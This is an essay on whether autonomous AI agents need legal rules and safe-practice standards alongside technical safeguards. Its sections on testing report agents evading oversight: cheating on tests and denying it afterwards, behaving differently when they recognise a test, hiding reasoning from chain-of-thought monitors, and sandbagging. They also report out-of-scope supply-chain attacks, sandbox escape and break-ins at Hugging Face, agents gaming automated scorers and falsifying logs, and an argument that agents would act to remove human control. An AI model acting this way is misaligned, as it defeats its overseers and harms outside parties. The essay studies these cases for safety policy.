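# Regulating autonomous AI alongside technical safety measures, and what safe practice standards could require

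## Autonomous AI, technical safety measures and the case for adding rules

An AI agent, or autonomous AI, is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Firms that build agents rely mostly on technical measures to keep them safe, such as training the underlying model to refuse harmful requests, testing it, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Some researchers, including some at AI companies, argue that rules are also needed to make firms use these measures and let outsiders check that they do. Whether they are right depends on what the technical measures can achieve, how firms behave without such rules, and whether anyone can write and enforce sensible rules for a technology that changes so quickly.

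### Agents and the firms behind them

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI agent might respond when a user asks for a better mobile phone contract. It retrieves a list of contracts from a price-comparison website, selects the best one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. An ordinary chatbot would only give advice. Because the agent makes the switch itself, a mistake may cost money before anyone has looked at it.

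The person in this example sets the aim and the software works out the means. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the power to set the aim "goal autonomy" and hold that only the human user has it. The user grants the agent "solution autonomy", the power to choose the means. Most of the difficulty for regulators comes from solution autonomy. The user wanted a cheaper contract and did not ask for a two-year lock-in or the loss of an old phone number, but the agent's solution may involve either. An agent can also change its plan as new information arrives and bring in other AI systems as helpers, so nobody can list its steps in advance.

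Experts have not agreed on when software counts as an agent. In a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) treat it as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic if it pursues more complex goals, handles more complex environments, plans and adapts more independently, and acts directly instead of only recommending actions. The general-purpose agents they describe consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and "scaffolding", which is software that turns the model's output into commands for a browser or another tool. The same model can therefore run in a harmless chatbot and in an agent with access to a bank account, and a test of the model alone does not cover access that someone adds later.

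That somebody is often a different firm. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service, and the user sets it to work. On the account that Reed and colleagues give, knowledge and control divide roughly like this:

| Role | In the phone example | Knows best | Often does not know | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the language model | The model's limits and known faults | How people will use it | Training and basic design |
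| Deployer | Builds the shopping assistant | The sector it serves | The developer's full findings; each user's plans | How it adapts the model and what it connects to it |
| User | Asks for a better contract | The purpose, and what a failure would cost | Limits and faults that others found earlier | The goal, and whether to use the agent at all |

Information does not pass easily along this chain, because firms keep what they know to themselves for commercial reasons and may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's. If a rule puts every duty on the user, the user is responsible for faults it cannot see or repair. Reed and colleagues would keep the user (in their cases a bank, an online platform or another regulated organisation) primarily responsible, and add duties for the others according to what each contributes,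 knows and can prevent.

The European Union's AI Act, the main statute in this field, has different names for these roles. In the Act, the developer is a "provider", the deployer is a "downstream provider" and the user is, confusingly, a "deployer".

### Technical safety measures

A technical safety measure is something that a developer or deployer builds into or around a system to prevent or limit harm. There are four main groups:

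- Safety training shapes what the model tends to do: people judge its responses, and further training makes the kind of response they prefer more likely.
- Testing before release puts the system through realistic tasks and deliberate attacks in a closed environment, so that the developer can find dangerous abilities and faults before the public has access.
- Containment limits what the system can reach, such as networks, accounts, files and tools, so that a bad decision does less damage.
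- Monitoring records what the system does while it runs, and gives a person or a program the power to stop it.

Each group of measures can partly make up for failures in the others. A payment limit on the phone-contract agent works even if safety training has failed, and a log of its actions may reveal a fault that no tester thought to look for. The measures also have drawbacks. Gabriel and colleagues point out that an assistant that asks too little before acting will make serious mistakes, while one that asks too much loses the convenience users wanted. A firm that adds safeguards may therefore end up with a slower or more tiresome product than its rival's, which is one reason to doubt that firms will always add them voluntarily.

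### Laws, standards, guidance and company policies

"Rules" can refer to several things, which differ in who writes them and in what happens to a firm that ignores them.

A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can punish a breach. Article 26 of the AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to keep logs, have competent people oversee the systems, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Official guidance, in which a public authority explains how to comply with a law, is not binding by itself. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the Act's transparency duties in July 2026, but a breach of the duties themselves can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

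A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on, usually within a standards body. Firms can choose whether to adopt it. In the United States, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from NIST, the federal standards agency, aims to produce voluntary guidelines that will inform industry-led standards for agents. A company policy is weaker still, since the firm can rewrite it. A "safe practice standard" can fall into any of these categories. It is a written statement of what a developer or deployer must do, specific enough for an outsider to check. It may begin as one firm's policy and later become law.

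A technical standard gains legal force when a law refers to it. The legislature can order firms to follow the standard, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the softer approach that the EU usually takes. The Commission asks the recognised European standards organisations to write a standard for a particular legal requirement. Their experts draft it, with Commission officials present as observers, and the Commission then assesses the text against the law. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act's *Article 40*, the law then presumes that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Firms can show compliance in other ways, so the standard is not strictly compulsory, but a firm that departs from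 it loses the considerable advantage of that presumption.

The AI Act's first standard of this kind shows that the method is promising but slow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard for quality management systems, meaning how organisations that provide AI systems run their work. It is not a standard for agents. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the Commission has since published the reference that gives firms the presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date this takes effect. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, citing the European Parliament's research service, reported in *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ* that the other standards were still in preparation; the original deadline had been April 2025.

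The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Who writes the standards also matters, because a standard that shifts the burden of proof acts partly as legislation, though its drafters are not legislators. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, pressed the Commission for more openness in the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

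### Where the argument comes from

The case for combining technical work with rules predates capable agents. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made it in *Frontier AI Regulation* for the most advanced general-purpose models. Contributors to the white paper came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every contributor endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why such models need special treatment: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in public use, and models spread fast through open release, imitation and theft. They wanted a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see into development, and a means of making firms comply. They thought voluntary certification was a useful start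 but would probably fall short. They also warned that regulating too early could lock in immature practices, burden safety research and strengthen the largest firms.

Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors extended the argument to autonomous systems in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. Agents were still clumsy then. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues held that month, participants asked an agent to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. The *Science* paper still called for preparation to start. It asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to build institutions that could enforce standards.

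The authors made the two requests together because they did not know whether technical work would solve the problems in time, and they expected competition to push firms to cut corners in the meantime. They proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. They also proposed that requirements tighten automatically as systems reach stated levels of capability. Both papers offer expert judgement and analogies with industries such as aviation and medicine, but neither measures how much harm a rule for AI would prevent.

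### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Technical measures cannot at present establish on their own that an agent is safe.
2. Without rules, developers and deployers will adopt known safe practices too little.
3. Governments can write useful rules now.
4. Someone outside the firm can check compliance.

If all four hold, governments have good reason to require safe practices and not merely recommend them.

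The claim about technical measures rests largely on the limits of testing. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a system may do in a slightly different setting what it did not do in the test. Containment can also fail, and Reed and colleagues cite the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's platform, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The claim applies only "at present", since a research breakthrough could make it false.

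Low adoption of safety measures is a separate problem. A firm may know exactly how to contain its agent, or have a perfect test available, and still not use it because a competitor is about to release first. But if reputation, customers and the fear of lawsuits already push firms to take enough precautions, a rule would add little besides paperwork.

Much of the disagreement is over whether rules worth their cost are possible yet. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists features that make AI hard to standardise, including random variation in its behaviour and a heavy dependence on data. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators know, or can learn, enough about how organisations use agents to prescribe how those organisations should manage the risks. They still favour compulsory exchange of information along the supply chain and safeguards that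 each organisation devises for its own case, and do not conclude that regulation should wait. Their doubt is therefore an argument against detailed instructions more than against rules as such.

A regulator can readily confirm that a firm ran a test or filed a report, but it is harder to tell whether the test made the agent safer. As Reed and colleagues note in their criticism of the AI Act, that depends on how well the rule's drafters chose the practices it requires. Regulators therefore need evidence that a practice works, as well as evidence that firms have adopted it.

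### Rules as a complement

Rules complement technical measures by ensuring that they are used, and do not replace them. Typical rules, according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), could require developers to assess risks, for instance by testing models for dangerous capabilities, and to put certain safety and security measures in place. Engineers would still do the testing, but the rule would require it and set how thorough it must be, who sees the result and what follows from a bad one. In the phone-contract case, software blocks an excessive payment. A rule can require the deployer to install that software and keep the logs. It can also require the developer to pass on any fault it discovers, which a payment limit cannot ensure.

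A legal duty to run a safety test does not make the test any better at finding faults, but a rule can also govern what firms do when the evidence is limited. Bengio and colleagues argue that decisions which depend on a system staying below a danger threshold need large safety margins, because tests miss things. A rule can require such a margin, or a narrower release, when a firm under commercial pressure would be inclined to accept a favourable test result and go ahead.

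Rules can also weaken the safety measures they rely on. Reed and colleagues warn that a firm may prefer not to monitor thoroughly, because monitoring produces evidence of the firm's own failures that a regulator may use against it. A rule that penalised firms for the failures they found, but not for failing to check, would give them a reason to monitor less.

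## What testing and technical safeguards cannot show

The simplest support for the first premise, about the limits of technical measures, is arithmetic that applies to any product which seldom fails.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer gives an agent n test tasks and sees no serious failure. If the runs are independent and the agent has the same chance p of failing each task, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would complete all n tasks without a serious failure less than one time in 20.

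Three hundred test runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, which may still be too few for a popular product. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day. That would be a nuisance if the failures were badly chosen phone contracts, but serious if they were break-ins.

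Small tests can miss failures that are not rare. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have nearly a one in five chance of seeing no such action. The rate pools results from different models and networks, so it is only an illustration, not the failure rate of any one agent.

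The formula also rests on assumptions that agents tend to break, such as the assumption that runs are independent. If agents share a server, a note one agent leaves there can change what hundreds of later agents do, and a thousand runs may then provide little more information than a few. Repeating tasks has a similar effect. A developer learns a lot about ten tasks from a thousand attempts at them, but not much about an eleventh.

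Test conditions must also resemble conditions of use. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes a later experiment that measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products instead of the lighter set-up used in research. A deployer who changes the instructions or adds tools could instead raise the rate, and more runs of the original test would not reveal the increase.

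Tests also reveal only the failures that testers notice. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it examined sometimes cheated in its cybersecurity tests, taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers questioned the models afterwards, the models often did not admit it. A tester who relied on the models' own accounts would have missed some of the cheating.

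OpenAI accepts in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document released with the model in September 2026, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Engineers in other fields face the same limit on what tests can show, but they partly overcome it by understanding how their machines work. They can calculate the load on a beam, so they do not need to test thousands of bridges to failure. Nobody can yet calculate a large language model's behaviour from its internal workings in a comparable way, so developers rely heavily on tests.

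### The argument that some agents cannot be tested safely

So far, this section has considered failures that happen by chance. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, considers agents that would have a reason to fail only when nobody could stop them. The article calls these long-term planning agents, meaning systems that choose between plans according to how well each serves a goal over a long period.

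1. A long-term planning agent selects the plan that it predicts will best serve its goal. For an agent built by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward for good results, that goal is future reward.
2. People can switch the agent off, correct it or withhold the reward. A plan that takes them out of the loop therefore ranks higher than one that leaves them in charge, provided that the agent has an opportunity to carry it out.
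3. Other long-term goals create the same incentive, because a system that people have switched off achieves none of them.
4. Tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to uncover this tendency. If the agent has no real opportunity to escape, the test does not show what it would do with one. If it has a real opportunity, the test is itself dangerous. And an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends.
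5. Developers should therefore not have permission to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

The incentive in the first three steps follows if the agent ranks plans in this way. Whether training produces such an agent is less certain. A system that earned rewards during training may have learned habits that earned them, without having future reward as its goal. Escaping is also risky, so an agent with a modest goal and a near deadline may do better by complying. Cohen and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting their proposal to agents that are capable enough and plan far enough ahead.

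Today's language-model agents fit the description only in part. Their developers first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning on tasks that usually last minutes, hours or days. An agent that works for two days on a software problem is not obviously pursuing anything beyond that problem. Yet the incentive may not need a long horizon. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were only trying to pass a test broke through the barriers around them because the barriers kept them from passing. That supports a weaker form of the second step, but it is not evidence of a general drive to escape human control. The outside investigators found that when the agents wrote about covering their tracks, they were reasoning about the automated scorer, not human overseers.

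The claim about testing is harder to judge. Tests have uncovered a good deal of misconduct, often with the agent's reasons written out in plain words. A defender of Cohen and colleagues can reply that testers catch only the agents that cannot yet hide their misconduct. This may be true, but it makes the claim difficult to refute, because misconduct in a test would confirm the danger and good behaviour is also what a deceptive agent would show. The claim is more useful as a warning that a good result proves little than as a forecast of what testers will find. Researchers can still test part of it by checking whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

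Banning "sufficiently capable" agents requires someone to decide which agents qualify, and if the argument is right, tests are a poor way to decide. This is presumably why the proposal relies on the resources used to build an agent, along with what the article's abstract in the EBSCO database calls mandatory reporting and production controls. Resources are easier to measure than intentions, but better methods can produce the same ability with fewer resources. A ban would also give up any good such agents might do, including under strict containment. Someone can reject the ban for these reasons and still accept that passing tests does not establish that an agent is safe.

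### Models that recognise a test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, while unawareness made them more common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that Bengio chaired, also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

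More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build for a system that can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together some of its past research.

Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. If the notes contain a plan to cheat, a monitoring program can flag it even when the final answer looks innocent. This works only as long as the notes reflect what the model is going to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating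 information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it has found no sign of hidden messages in the notes. The evidence therefore concerns what Astra can do rather than what it usually does, but monitors are meant to catch unusual behavior. According to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, merely telling Astra about a monitor can also make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, even without an instruction to evade monitoring.

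Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Some outside experts fear that other companies will copy and extend a new design used in Astra until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque to humans (Fortune, 2026). This is a prediction about competitors, not a finding about Astra, but it means developers cannot assume monitoring will get easier.

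### Two tests of Astra, two answers

AISI's test of Astra before its release shows how much a result depends on the test. AISI tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. It ran the model in a simulation, so no real system was at risk, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

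AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which is a useful safeguard only if a person answers, but it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

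OpenAI had also tested whether the same two models stayed within scope, and its results ranked them in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket sells software security and has an interest in alarming results, but the figures are OpenAI's. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the tests set different tasks. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so a weaker model might score well simply because its attempts failed. Still, a buyer who saw only OpenAI's result would think Astra reliably stays within scope.

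The AISI figures do not estimate how Astra behaves in public use, where the filters are on. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that noticed signs of a simulation may have behaved differently from one that believed the targets were real. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It also says that how to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed remains an open technical question.

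In December 2026 AISI published a result relevant to containment from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building the network took five months and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

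There are good reasons not to read too much into this result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security staff were watching the network, that AISI had turned some protections off, and that a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI had also asked the models to break in. But the result shows how quickly evidence about containment can go out of date. A firm could have found that its barriers stopped Sol in every test and still learned almost nothing about whether they would stop Astra.

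### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 these problems occurred together outside a simulation. OpenAI was running several models, including a research model it did not intend to release, on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to get out.

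OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the shared service, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

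Within a day, agents had found a new way to exchange messages, and soon afterwards another unknown flaw gave them internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using login details that users had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

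OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks they could not solve as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

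The evidence is unusually rich but has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove confidential details from their report. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents made mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records planted by the agents under investigation, though every case the researchers found was a small and obvious experiment. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Anyone relying on logs as proof of good behaviour would want to know which is right.

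Much of what went wrong had a known remedy. The middle column below lists measures OpenAI could have taken with existing knowledge, and the right-hand column lists what nobody yet knows how to ensure.

| What happened | What known practice could have done | What no known technique ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages through a shared service | Given each run its own isolated copy of the service | That agents find no other channel |
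| Staff saw warning signs and let testing continue | Stopped the tests until someone had explained the signs | That every dangerous action sets off an alarm |
| Agents received impossible tasks | Removed tasks that no model had ever solved | That agents do not cheat on tasks that are merely hard |
| Agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw | Run the test with no route to the internet at all | That complex software contains no unknown flaws |
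| Training had rewarded some forms of cheating | Reviewed training records for cheating sooner | That a trained model stays within bounds in new situations |

Some of these remedies would have been less effective than they appear. After the July crash, OpenAI removed the shared login that had made the first message board possible, but the agents built another using only the basic access they needed to install software. Removing unsolved tasks might have had a larger effect. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. But without those tasks, a developer could not use them to learn when a model first solves something that no earlier model could.

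OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to check it. Someone also has to respond to an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly focuses on the missed signs, because the alert of 27 June worked but testing continued.

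Known practice could therefore probably have prevented the breach, but not the agents' attempts. The breach is better evidence that firms do not always use the measures they have than that technical measures are limited. The attempts do bear on those limits. OpenAI describes this sort of cheating as a long-standing problem in all current leading language models, and its own training had made the problem worse without anybody noticing at the time.

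Anthropic and AISI each lost control of a test in the same year as OpenAI, although all three had strong reasons to be careful. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI, whose job is to test such models safely, had its own incident with a Claude model.

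### What layered safeguards would have to show

A system with several safeguards may not need any one of them to be perfect. OpenAI's report therefore calls for several independent barriers, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them at once. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also describes layering as a way to make systems more robust. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in 100, and they fail independently, only one attack in a million gets past all three.

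Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts would all fail together once in a million attempts, but only if they fail independently. If one weakness defeats all three, the rate is one in 100. Independence is doubtful when the same agent can study each safeguard, try again after a failure and share what it learns. A stronger model may also weaken several safeguards together. AISI warns that sandboxing and monitoring could both become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure to confirm a rate of one in a million directly. It would instead have to argue for the figure from the design of the safeguards, with evidence that they do not share a weakness.

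Researchers can collect evidence of that kind. They can instruct a capable model to attack the whole set of safeguards, as OpenAI did with its monitors, and count how often it gets through. They can disable one layer at a time to see whether the others still hold. They can also compare how a model behaves when it recognises a test and when it does not, and send false alarms to see whether staff stop the run. A favourable result would have to hold for the tools and task lengths that customers will use, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each substantially stronger model. Better research could reduce the work this takes, and a way to read a model's intentions from its internal workings would change the situation completely.

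Technical measures may already be enough for some agents. If the phone-contract agent can reach only one price-comparison site and make only one payment of at most £50, an ordinary program can enforce both limits whatever the language model does, and an engineer can check that program line by line. The worst outcome is then a bad contract and a small loss. The argument that technical measures are not enough is much stronger for agents that write and run their own code, work for days and have access to the open internet.

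## Whether developers would adopt safe practices without a rule

The Hugging Face breach was one lapse at one company, so it does not establish the second premise, that firms will underuse known safe practices without rules. Firms might take enough care without a new rule because they have promised to, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause, or because customers demand it.

### What customers can reward

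A firm whose agent makes expensive mistakes can expect to lose customers. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites a survey in which 60% of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after one mistake. In another survey, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People do not always do what they tell surveys they will, but a company that wants access to their bank accounts needs to earn their trust, so it would probably put a spending limit on the phone-contract agent even if no law required one.

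Firms that use agents in their own business have a similar interest, since they bear many of the losses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. This apparently sensible caution doesn't show what firms would do without rules, because financial firms already work under detailed ones, and the FCA, which supervises them, wants their senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems.

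Pressure from customers does less to protect people who are not customers. Hugging Face could not have avoided OpenAI's agents by choosing a different supplier. In a milder example from Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), an agent with access to a user's inbox may process personal data about correspondents who have never used the service and so have no subscription to cancel.

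Even paying customers can reward only the safety practices they can see, and developers disclose little about them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, in public documents and through correspondence with the companies. They found no information for about one in six of the 1,350 entries overall, and for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%). Only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

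The Index records what companies disclose, and a company may test thoroughly but publish nothing, perhaps to keep its methods from rivals or attackers. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and they left out safety work on the underlying models, although nearly all of the agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents. The figures therefore cannot show how many developers neglect safety, but they do weaken the argument from self-interest. A buyer who cannot tell a well-contained agent from a poorly contained one has no reason to pay more for the safer one, so the careful firm bears a cost that its rival avoids.

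### The chemical industry's voluntary code

An industry can try to solve this problem by setting its own standard. The American chemical industry did so in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, and economists have measured what followed. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe an industry that badly needed to improve its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

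The industry's trade association required its members, about 180 firms, to adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution to cut. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside the firm had to check the assessment, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

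King and Lenox give reasons to expect either success or failure. Meetings at which chief executives compared their progress might embarrass the laggards, spread good methods and change what managers regarded as normal. But firms with poor records might join to look respectable, and members might adopt the codes without following them. Outsiders could even find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones once both were members.

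The results supported the pessimists. In one of King and Lenox's statistical models, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between the firms, membership had no significant effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that such comparisons could make the programme look worse than it was, because firms that found pollution hard to cut may have joined to learn from others.

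They tried to remove this bias in a study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 by using circumstances at a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join Responsible Care. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for instance, might persuade a company to join but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Members' plants still did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, their air pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose by 7–9% relative to those plants. The number of employees is a rough substitute for output, and the method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not spread to the firm's other plants. Still, two studies with different methods did not find the promised improvement.

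In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's defender responded that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. Both studies cover the years before that change, so they are evidence against codes without outside checks or penalties, not against every voluntary code. American nuclear operators had a stronger arrangement, in which they policed one another backed by the federal nuclear regulator. According to King and Lenox, the operators' industry body twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

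A voluntary code might work better in frontier AI than in chemicals because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Economists have long argued that small groups cooperate more easily, since a leading member may gain enough from the industry's good name to bear more than its share of the cost. But competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. AI companies have supported an exemption, according to Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposes it (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). AI agents' misconduct also has no public register comparable to the one for chemical pollution, so researchers would find it much harder to discover that an AI code had failed.

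### Promises and pauses at AI companies

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and most companies scored zero for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores depend on disclosure, though, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail.

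Anthropic had made an unusually strong promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the second premise predicts, since competition can outweigh even a sincere wish to stop. A promise that holds only while a firm is comfortably ahead gives little protection in a close race, though Anthropic did at least change its policy in public, which allowed others to object.

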